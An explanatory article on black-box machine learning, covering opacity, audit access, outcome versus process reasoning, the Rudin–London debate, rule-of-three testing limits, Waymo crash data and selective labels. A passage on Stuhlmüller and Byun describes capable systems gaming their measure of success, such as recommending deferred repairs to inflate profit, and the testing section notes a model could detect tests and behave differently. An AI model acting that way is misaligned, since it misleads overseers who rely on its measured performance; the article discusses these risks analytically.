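# Black-box machine learning systems and the difficulty of inspecting them before their outcomes are known

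## What makes a trained model a black box

In machine learning, a black box is a model whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot see or do not understand. Lenders use such models to score applicants, and insurers use them to predict how much care a patient will need. The large language models behind chatbots are the biggest examples. Anyone with access to a lender's model can enter an applicant's details and get a score, but explaining the score is much harder, sometimes because a company keeps the model's workings secret and sometimes because nobody, including the model's makers, can follow them.

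Inspecting a model before use matters most where mistakes are slow to show. A lender learns whether a loan was a good idea months or years after the model scored it, and by then has scored thousands of other people with the same model. Finding a fault by inspecting the model beforehand would reduce the harm done during that wait. Whether inspection can find such faults depends first on how these models are made.

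### How training produces a rule

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses about 10,000 real applications by homeowners for credit secured on their homes. Each record holds 23 facts about the applicant's credit history and a label showing whether the applicant fell at least 90 days behind on payments within 24 months of opening the account. A developer wants a function that takes the 23 facts and returns a risk score.

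A developer who uses a neural network chooses only the general shape of that function. The network takes in the facts as numbers and passes them through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple fixed operation and passes the result on, and the last layer produces a score. The weights in those sums, plus a constant for each neuron, are the model's parameters. They usually start as random numbers, so the first scores are useless.

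Training fixes this by trial and correction, in a procedure that Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out in general terms. A program runs examples through the network and measures the error with a loss function, for instance the squared difference between the score and the right answer. If the network gives 0.3 to someone who in fact defaulted (right answer: 1), the loss is 0.7 squared, or 0.49. The program then works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

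new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in the weight)

This is gradient descent, and the program repeats it many times. The developer then tries the network on a test set of records kept out of training. If the network does well, it usually goes into use. If not, the developer changes some settings and trains it again.

Nobody decides how a trained credit model should weigh a missed payment against a long credit history. OpenAI describes the developer's role in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025): "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge."

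### What a reader finds in the weights

Suppose a bank officer writes a rule by hand, using two facts: missed payments in the past year and years of credit history.

1. Refuse anyone with three or more missed payments.
2. Refuse anyone with one or two missed payments and less than five years of history.
3. Approve everyone else.

Anybody can work out what this rule will do with an applicant who has not yet walked in, and can argue with line 2 if five years seems harsh. Now suppose the bank trains a network on the same two facts, with two neurons between the inputs and the score, and training ends with the following weights. (The numbers are invented, and small enough to check by hand.)

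- Neuron A = 2 × missed payments − years of history, or 0 if that is negative
- Neuron B = missed payments − 2, or 0 if that is negative
- Risk score = 3 × A − 4 × B

The values of A and B for a particular applicant are activations. The parameters stay fixed once training ends, while the activations differ from applicant to applicant. Here are the scores for two people:

| Missed payments | Score with 1 year of history | Score with 10 years of history |
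| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | −4 |

Someone who reads only the first weight, the 2 on missed payments, would conclude that missed payments raise the risk score. This is true for an applicant with one year of history. With ten years, neuron A stays at zero, so that weight has no effect on any score in the table, and the third missed payment makes the applicant look *safer*. No bank would want this, and nobody could guess it from the 2, because it results from the combination of the −4, neuron B's threshold and neuron A's output of zero.

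The size of a single weight is also partly an accident. Multiply the two weights going into neuron A by ten, divide the 3 coming out of it by ten, and every applicant gets the same score as before. Swapping A and B changes nothing either. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the general form. Write W₁ for the weights going into the middle neurons, W₂ for those coming out, σ for the neurons' fixed operation and P for any reshuffling of the neurons. Then

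W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x)

for every input x, so the reshuffled network is the same function. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 such orderings. Chance enters through the random start as well: according to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), networks trained on the same data from different starting weights end up far apart in their weights and yet express similar functions.

These symmetries are less of an obstacle than they look, though. The product of the weights into and out of neuron A (2 × 3 = 6) survives the rescaling, and a patient reader who takes the weights in combination can work out everything the little network does. What defeats the reader is the number of combinations. A network with 23 inputs and ten middle neurons has 251 parameters. Each of its neurons can be on or off for a given applicant, which allows up to 1,024 patterns, and each pattern amounts to a formula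 of its own. Large language models have billions of weights. (Researchers dispute whether single neurons in such models have meanings that a person can read.)

### Three sources of opacity

People call a model a "black box" either because they are not allowed to look inside it or because they look and do not understand what they see. In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, Cofone traces opacity to deliberate secrecy, a lack of training in the people affected, and the technical complexity of the system.

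Even a quite simple model can be a black box if its owner keeps it secret. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool, to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It is a black box only because its owner does not publish it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reports that experts designed COMPAS by hand from surveys, and that its documentation suggests people could understand it if it were published.

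Whether a model is opaque depends partly on the reader's expertise. Most loan applicants could not understand the two-neuron network above, but a statistics student could work it out in ten minutes. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) ties opacity to the user as well as the system, and adds that someone competent to understand a model in principle may still fail because it has too many weights to go through.

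Some opacity lies in the model itself and would remain even if the model were disclosed to people with statistical training. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) calls this opacity intrinsic because even full access to the weights may not reveal what caused a given output. Stein and Raidl distinguish prediction opacity, not knowing what patterns a finished network encodes, from learning opacity, not understanding how training produced that network. Developers have complete access to the training process but still struggle to explain much of what happens in it. Stein and Raidl attribute this to the training dynamics: small differences in the starting weights can grow, each update affects the next, and the path depends on the training data. From this conceptual argument, they conclude only that some sources of opacity "may" be irreducible. They leave open whether someone could come to understand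 a particular finished network.

### The objection that opacity is a choice

Cofone accepts that technical complexity is real but thinks it gets far too much of the blame for opacity. Cofone's main example is nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. A US Senate investigation found that the insurer's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the tool came into use. According to a lawsuit, about nine in ten appealed denials were reversed, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. The company fought for years to limit what it had to disclose, until a federal court ordered it in March 2026 to produce internal documents.

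The nine-in-ten figure is not the tool's overall error rate, since the few people who appealed may well have had the strongest cases. Cofone's point still holds, because the company's records contained the denial, appeal and reversal rates, and nobody needed to understand the model's weights to read them.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that whoever builds a system decides how opaque it will be by choosing what kind of model to use. They add that a more explainable model often performs only slightly worse.

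People can measure that last claim, usually with the AUROC (some authors write AUC). It is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case, here a defaulter, than to a randomly chosen negative one. If two borrowers defaulted, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three repaid, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of a defaulter and a repayer. The defaulter has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. It therefore doesn't show whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of default.

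Chen and colleagues compared ordinary neural networks with their own readable model on the homeowners' records. Their model also has two layers, but each middle unit receives only a few related facts and has a name, such as "Delinquency". They also forced the risk score to move in the sensible direction for certain facts, which rules out reversals like the one in the toy network. The readable model reached an AUROC of 0.806 and the best neural network 0.800, a gap much smaller than the variation between test portions of the data. Data preparation mattered more, since the same neural network reached only 0.750 on the raw facts. Rudin reports a similar result for COMPAS: a list of three if-then rules, using age, sex and number of past offences, predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS on data from one Florida county.

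So for records like these the objection seems largely right, and a lender who chooses the network also chooses its opacity. But the comparisons don't support a much broader conclusion, because both use short tables in which every column already means something to a person. Even Rudin, who doubts that high-stakes decisions ever need a black box, grants that deep networks brought major gains in recognising images. The owner of a model that writes essays can still disclose its error rates and training data, but has no equally capable readable model to switch to.

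### Levels of access

How much an outsider can learn about a model depends on the access its owner allows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access. The right-hand column below applies them to the toy network's fault, which is that a third missed payment lowers the risk score.

| Access | What the inspector gets | How the fault could come to light |
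| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Permission to submit inputs and read outputs | The inspector happens to try someone with ten years of history and three missed payments |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as activations or the probabilities behind an output | Neuron B switches on just as the score drops |
| White-box | All weights, activations and gradients, and permission to train the model further | The inspector calculates where an extra missed payment lowers the score |
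| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, the developer's own test results | The training records turn out to include hardly any long-standing customers with three missed payments |

Casper and colleagues also describe de facto white-box access, in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights. Outside-the-box access is separate from the other kinds, because an inspector can have every weight of a model and know nothing about the data behind it. White-box access allows a person to examine a model but does not by itself explain how the model works. A person can understand a network of two neurons by looking at its weights, but a model with billions of weights requires further analysis. In practice, negotiation and law determine who gets which kind of access.

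### Outputs, outcomes and the time between them

A model's output is what it immediately returns, such as a score, a label or a piece of text. The outcome is what later happens, such as a borrower defaulting or a patient recovering. Training and testing on the loan records use outcomes that have already been recorded, but a new applicant has no outcome yet.

A fault in a loan model could show up at several stages. Before training, someone could notice that the records leave out certain kinds of borrower. After training, an inspector with white-box access can examine the weights before the model has affected anyone. During testing, a developer compares the model's outputs with known outcomes and can, for the first time, calculate an AUROC on cases that were not in the training data. Release is the last chance to correct a fault before it affects applicants.

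Within weeks of a model's release, its owner can see how many people it turns down and from which groups, and can count complaints and appeals, as UnitedHealth could have done with nH Predict. Outcomes take longer, and some arrive later than others. A borrower who never makes a payment shows up as a default after about three months, but by the definition in the homeowners' records, the lender can call a loan good only after 24 months. The lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A lender that opens 1,000 accounts a month will have opened about 24,000 with the same model by the time the first month's borrowers reach two years.

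## Arguments for trusting a system by its results or by its workings

A lender choosing a model today cannot wait two years to see whether the first borrowers repay. It can judge the model by its results on old loans or by how it works. People disagree about which is the better reason to trust a model, and much of the disagreement depends on how soon outcomes arrive and whether anyone can undo a mistake.

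### Outcome reasoning

Rodu and Baiocchi (2020), in *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate*, use the term "outcome reasoning" for trusting an algorithm because it predicted well on new cases. Someone who reasons this way needs no view about why it predicted well. The usual setting is the common task framework, in which an organiser publishes a fixed set of data, states what entrants must predict, chooses a measure of error and ranks the entries on cases held back. The Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, worked this way. Rodu and Baiocchi credit the framework with much of the progress in machine learning, because fast computation replaces slow proofs and entrants whose attempts fail can simply try again.

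The older practice, called model reasoning, is to check whether a model agrees with what people know about the problem before using it. For instance, an expert can check whether each coefficient in a linear regression has the expected sign. A bank officer who checked the two-neuron credit network this way would have objected that a third missed payment lowered the risk score.

A ranking shows that one algorithm beat another on particular data. Rodu and Baiocchi imagine a court that holds a contest for a tool to predict reoffending. Company A wins with an algorithm nobody can understand, Company B comes second with a secret one, and Company C comes third with a linear regression it is willing to publish. The court picks A, but the contest covered only past defendants, and the court needs a tool for future ones. Rodu and Baiocchi think outcome reasoning, which judges an algorithm by its results,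 can justify using it in the world only if the problem meets four conditions.

| Condition | What has to hold | A problem that fails it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement | Someone can compare new predictions with what then happened | Reoffending: a court that jails everyone with a high score never learns who would have reoffended |
| Adaptability | The owner can correct the algorithm before the world moves on | Presidential elections: voters' priorities may have changed by the next one |
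| Resilience | The people concerned can bear the errors that build up meanwhile | Any use in which an error may kill or wrongly jail someone |
| Agnosis | They can accept an algorithm that contradicts their beliefs | Investing for a family that wants to check the algorithm against its ethics |

Recommendation systems generally meet all four conditions. If a problem fails even one, Rodu and Baiocchi want model reasoning before release. Whether a problem meets the conditions also depends on whose position is considered. A hospital administrator who runs an automated symptom checker sees what happens to thousands of patients and can improve the checker, but each patient gets one prediction and gains nothing from later improvements. Lending looks similar. A bank can absorb some bad loans and retrain its model, but an applicant it wrongly refuses can't absorb the error in the same way.

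A strict reading of the conditions rules out some uses that seem harmless. Researchers at the Pew Research Center wanted to know which of 44,792 Facebook posts by members of Congress dealt with sexual assault. They labelled about 500 by hand, trained a classifier to label the rest and spot-checked a few. This use necessarily fails the measurement condition, because the purpose was to avoid reading the rest of the posts. Rodu and Baiocchi accept it anyway because little harm follows if the classifier is wrong. They suggest treating the conditions as matters of degree, with more checking where errors would do more harm, but they give no thresholds. A lender can therefore use the framework to work out what to discuss and with whom, but two lenders could apply it honestly and reach different decisions about the same model.

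### Judging the steps

Some questions do not yet have results to measure because their answers will not be known for decades. Stuhlmüller and Byun were considering such questions in 2022 when they set out the views of Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant. They describe a spectrum. At one end, developers adjust a whole system according to its final results. At the other, people break a task into steps they understand and judge each step on its merits.

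Their example of the second kind is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, and not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. (Engineers do, of course, test modules on the ground, where results come quickly. Their confidence in the untried whole therefore owed something to outcomes for the parts.)

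Developers could train a neural network to give business advice by rewarding decisions about trades, product launches and hiring that turned out to make money. They could instead train it to imitate decisions that a human supervisor, helped by other AI tools, judged sound in advance. A system between these two approaches would propose only decisions that looked sound in advance and use a black-box predictor of long-term results to choose among them.

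Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to judge a system by the steps it takes. The first is that people can judge steps even when outcomes are unavailable. Nobody can train a system on the thirty-year consequences of a policy, but people can check whether an analysis of the policy used good studies and drew sensible inferences from them. The second is that judging steps avoids rewarding a system for gaming the measure of success. Every such measure is a stand-in for what people want, and corrupting it may be easier for a capable enough system than doing the job. For example, an adviser rewarded for quarterly profit could recommend putting off repairs, which would make the accounts look excellent for a while.

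Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that "the history of machine learning is the bitter lesson of outcomes winning." Early systems for vision and language had parts that people had designed and understood. Developers replaced them with networks trained end to end, in which training adjusts every part at once to improve the final result. The older designs now do much worse on standard tests. They also grant that end-to-end training can almost always improve a system on any single measure.

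The victories came in fields with plenty of labelled examples, so they don't refute the claim about tasks without outcomes. They also don't show that judging the steps works for those tasks. Judging the steps works only if people can split a long task into short pieces that make sense separately, and Stuhlmüller and Byun call this the fundamental problem still to solve. The victories don't refute the claim about gaming either, since a system that games a measure will also score well on it.

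The concession does more harm to their hope that step-by-step systems will last. Once developers can measure overall success, they are strongly tempted to train the whole system on that measure, and the parts then lose their separate meanings. Stuhlmüller and Byun suggest that an advanced system could itself reject such changes. One reader who commented on Ought's post asked why anyone would build in such a rule under pressure to improve results, and thought modular systems more likely to survive because reusing general-purpose parts is cheaper. A system can also game process feedback, because a decision can look sound to a supervisor without being sound. Researchers have since trained models with both kinds of feedback to compare them.

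### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin is concerned with decisions whose errors harm people who cannot undo them. A prisoner may spend extra years in jail because someone mistyped an entry in a risk score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. COMPAS, a tool for predicting rearrest, uses more than 130 factors. If each factor has a 1% chance of being entered wrongly, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, compared with about 3% for a rule that uses only age, sex and past offences. A hidden formula also makes it hard for a judge to account for what the score leaves out. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

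The common remedy is to keep the black box and add an explanation, usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin argues that such explanations must sometimes be wrong. A perfect imitation would make the black box unnecessary, because people could use the imitation instead. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misdescribes it in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Even an imitation that agrees closely may mislead, because two models can give the same answers using different facts.

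*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) argues that post hoc explanations can be useful even though they are approximations. Human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgment, and scientists learn from models they know to be false. An imperfect explanation still teaches a doctor something about a system if it helps the doctor predict how the output would change for a slightly different patient. This argument doesn't help a defendant who needs to know whether an explanation is right in one particular case.

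Explanations also introduce faults, and Rudin warned that anyone who adds one has two models to troubleshoot. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports that the obvious way of reading one output of LIME, a tool that fits a simple model around a single prediction, reversed every explanation. The researchers noticed the error during development and wrote a test to guard against it.

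Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Either rule would have little effect if readable models usually performed much worse.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives a reason to expect only a small gap in accuracy between simple and complex models. The statistician Leo Breiman had written in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity conflict. Rudin answers with the Rashomon effect, Breiman's name for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Suppose two borrowers have identical records and only one defaults. No model that uses only the records can predict both outcomes correctly. Where such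 noise is common, it limits the accuracy of even good models, and many models come close to that limit. If simple models can roughly imitate complex ones, some of the models near the limit will be simple. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac, had told Breiman at the time that a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights.

The argument depends on noise, which limits how accurate any model can be. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so noise sets no such limit there, and extra complexity can keep improving accuracy. Rudin puts image recognition and language among these low-noise problems, which would explain why neural networks dominate there but not on records of loans or arrests.

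Finding the simple model takes work. The program behind the three-rule alternative to COMPAS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must cut the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Searches like this are hard in general, although this one took under a minute on the Florida data. Someone who knows the field also has to decide which facts the rules may use. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) counts this specialist work as a separate trade-off, and quotes particle physicists who expect performance to fall as well.

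Rudin answers that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model, and that people who can read a model can help improve it. When Rudin's team tried to predict manhole fires in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which turns a simple weighted sum into a probability. Power engineers could read the regression, and their comments helped the team find problems in the data.

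In measurements from 2026, readable models performed as well as black boxes or slightly worse. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the black box reached an AUROC of 0.917 and a readable model 0.900, so the black box would correctly order about 17 more of every thousand pairs of a positive and a negative case. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) examined where the gap arises, using 21,574 donated kidneys. Readable rules added almost no error on the organs about which they were most certain, and most of the extra error came from less certain cases. An average can therefore hide that readability reduces accuracy mainly in hard cases.

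### London's case from medicine

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made the opposite argument for medicine. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and have used lithium to steady patients' moods for decades although researchers still cannot explain its effect. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which advises doctors against straightforward use of opaque AI, calls this the best objection to its own argument.

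London holds that careful testing is often more reliable than the theories meant to explain its results. For example, surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. London also argues that patients are harmed when accuracy is lost. Suppose an opaque model finds 90 of every 100 cancers and a readable one finds 88. A hospital that insists on the readable model misses two more cancers in every hundred, and should be able to give those patients a good reason for its choice.

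Rudin's main proposal bars a black box only when a readable model does equally well, so it doesn't conflict with London's objection to giving up accuracy. Rudin and London disagree about cases where a readable model scores slightly lower in tests and someone has to decide whether the chance to spot a fault is worth the lost accuracy.

London's comparison also depends on how a model was tested. The record of aspirin and lithium supports an opaque model that has been through a randomised trial, but gives little support to one that has only outscored other models. Baiocchi and Rodu (2021), in *Reasoning Using Data*, place randomised trials in a separate category from outcome reasoning. In a trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so a large difference in health between the groups is probably due to the treatment. A high AUROC on old scans shows only that a model ranks scans well, and patients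 may do no better when doctors use it.

Rodu and Baiocchi contradict London about drugs, writing that agencies do not typically approve a drug on trial evidence alone and also want a detailed hypothesis about its mechanism. The case of lithium is hard to reconcile with this claim, unless agencies accept a plausible hypothesis without proof.

### Answers from 2025 and 2026

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. One reply to London in their review is that a drug's measured effect usually carries over to other hospitals, while a model's accuracy can drop sharply at another hospital in the same city. Blackman and Veerapen answer that doctors can compare their patients with the people in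 the training data without understanding the model, and that a model with a sensible-looking explanation can also fail in a new hospital. They accept opaque tools when a clinician makes the final decision, but see a compelling case against letting such tools act alone.

They also offer what they call a mathematical truth. Readable models are a subset of all possible models, so

best accuracy among readable models ≤ best accuracy among all models

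The best possible model is at least as accurate as the best possible interpretable model, but this settles less than defenders of black boxes suggest, because a developer has to find a model from limited data. Rudin argues that on noisy problems the two are nearly equal in accuracy, and that a search restricted to interpretable models may even find the better model.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reject the choice between trials and explanations. Trials are slow and expensive, and their results go out of date. A developer who can see that a model relies on something medically implausible can drop it before any patient enrols. They also question the comparison of AI tools with drugs. Hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines because operators have to understand how the machines can go wrong, and Cinà and colleagues think AI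 tools may be more like these machines than like drugs.

The choice between these arguments depends largely on when outcomes become known. London's argument works best when a trial can measure the effect within a reasonable time, when doctors can stop if patients do worse, and when they go on using the same thing they tested. A developer who updates a model every few months breaks the last condition, even if the trial went perfectly. Stuhlmüller and Byun focus instead on tasks whose outcomes come too late or never, and they fear that a powerful system gaming its performance measure could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

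Rudin assumes that errors are hard to reverse and that people can recognise faults in a model. But her argument also depends on outcomes, because the claim that three rules match COMPAS's accuracy rests on records of who was arrested again within two years. Reading the rules shows what they predict for a 19-year-old man, but not whether police will arrest him. People who read a model can find faults that conflict with what they already know, but reading it is much less useful when the world has changed in a way nobody has noticed.

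Decisions to stop treating a patient pose a particular problem for London's approach. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* weighs an opaque model's greater accuracy against the need for openness, since disputes over stopping treatment often arise when doctors are not open about their reasons. Accuracy is also hard to establish, because if doctors withdraw treatment when a model predicts death, the patient will probably die and nobody will learn whether the prediction was right. A hospital could first run the model without showing doctors its predictions, then compare them with what happened to patients whose treatment continued, but those patients may differ from the ones whose treatment doctors stopped.

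*Epistemic Compression* (2026) favours simple models where conditions change, partly because owners can update them with little data. For more routine predictions, it makes the testable forecast that by 2029, in trials across several hospitals, large black-box models will often fail to beat established simple scores by 0.05 AUROC or more at predicting death, readmission and sepsis. The forecast is fairly bold because the paper's evidence comes from the limited set of fields in which researchers have published tests under changed conditions.

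## What testing and outcome data can show before a failure

Anyone who trusts a model because of its results has to decide how many good results are enough. A few hundred test cases will reveal a common error, but finding a rare one takes far more. A short calculation gives the number needed.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of its uses, and each use is independent of the others. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n passes and no failures wants to know how large p could be before such a lucky run becomes hard to believe. The usual cut-off is 5%, so set

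(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. (The 95% describes the procedure: if the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one run in twenty would come out clean. It doesn't mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of being safe.)

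A tester needs about 300,000 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000. This is still a weak guarantee for a chatbot with ten million uses a day, since a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean about 100 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million trials without a failure, equal to three days of use. A single failure among the 300,000 trials would raise the upper bound to about 1 in 63,000.

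The calculation also assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the same mix as real use. Testers who write 300 questions and rephrase each a thousand times have 300,000 trials, but may learn little more than they would from the original 300. More trials also don't help if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

### Miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles, the distance a driverless fleet would have to cover without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. This would take 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, and Google's fleet had only 55 cars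 at the time.

This is a minimum, because it assumes that nothing goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distances for less perfect cars and for less serious events:

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
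| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate lower than the human one, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The relative error of a count is inversely proportional to its square root, so estimating the death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. The test in the last row has a one-in-five chance of missing a real improvement. If the cars were only 5% better than people, the same test would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish a fleet's death rate before release.

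A contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers, in a thread called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, thought this reasoning unrealistic because it ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody builds a car without precautions that give some confidence in advance, so the useful question is how much confidence the miles add. Suppose, using invented rates, that a car causes either 0.1 or 2 deaths per 100 million miles, and that it then covers 100 million miles without a death. The safer car would do this about 90% of the time and the dangerous one about 14%. An engineer who was 50% sure of having the safer car should now be 87% sure, and one who was 90% sure should now be 98% sure. The contributor concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence. Initial confidence is hard to get for a black box, since engineers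 usually get much of it from understanding the design.

### What Waymo's mileage settles

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's minimum. But that minimum applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and one death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison.

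The mileage supports much firmer conclusions about injuries. Based on Waymo's percentages, human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 1,024 injury crashes, while Waymo's cars had about 183, or 82% fewer. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures are about 58 for human drivers and 3 for Waymo's cars. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they vary with the kind of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected.

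An outside study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found a similar result. It used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers. In Austin, their crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small. The researchers also warned that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, partly because companies don't have to report their mileage and only Waymo does so voluntarily.

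Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, since its cars have driven too little on freeways, and none of its cities gets much snow. Waymo also pools the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them would leave too few for each. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, said that constant changes to the cars and their software make firm conclusions difficult (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo checks each new release against separate safety criteria before using it. The comparison is therefore very good evidence about the releases it covers, but it is evidence about the next release only to the extent that those checks would catch a change for the worse.

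### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers who certify aircraft software met this problem long before driverless cars. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered what black-box testing can establish about such software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A typical target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, or about ten billion hours between failures on average. Testers who ran one copy until it failed would wait about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years, and a single failure would still give a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

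Programmers fix each bug they find, and the program gets better. Butler and Finelli examined whether the trend of improvement could replace some of the testing. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

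Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to 1.3 years. A credit model can score a million old applications in very little time, but testers also have to determine whether each answer is right. Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than producing the answer. Under the definition in the homeowners' loan records, checking an answer takes up to two years.

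Later writers on software safety reached similar conclusions. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood found that scientific grounds support only relatively modest claims of reliability. The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

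### How many decisions go out before anyone knows

Some faults will get through testing, and the harm they do depends on how soon somebody notices. As a rough estimate,

faulty decisions before correction = uses per day × failure rate × days until people see the outcome and withdraw the system

Suppose a lender uses a model to approve 1,000 loans a day and learns after 12 months whether each loan has gone bad. By the time the results for the first day's loans come in, the model has approved 365,000. If 2% of those were mistakes that a sound model would have avoided, that is 7,300 mistakes. The lender still has to spot the pattern, find the cause and replace the model. If that takes two months, the model will approve another 60,000 loans, including 1,200 more mistakes.

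Testing beforehand limits the damage but may not remove it. If the model passes 10,000 independent test cases without a particular fault, the fault rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three, which would mean up to about 110 faulty decisions over the year's 365,000 loans. When a driverless car enters a closed road, by contrast, the fault is visible within seconds, so the last term of the formula is mostly the time its owner takes to react.

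A lender can find large faults in a model sooner by watching for the earliest defaults, which appear after about 90 days and 90,000 loans. But a model that misjudges people who pay for ten months and then stop will look fine at three months.

### Why outcomes can mislead after they arrive

A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and a court never learns whether a defendant it kept in jail would have turned up for trial. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, call this the problem of selective labels.

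When outcomes are known only for the people who were approved, the rate for the whole group can be very uncertain. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, the lender approves 600, and 30 of those default. The other 400 might all have repaid or all have defaulted, so the default rate for the whole group could be anything from 3% to 43%. Statistical corrections can narrow the range, but only by making assumptions about the people who were refused. The lender eventually learns which of its loans defaulted, but never which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could find out more by approving some risky applicants at random, if it is willing to pay for the defaults, but a judge can't ethically release defendants at random for the same purpose.

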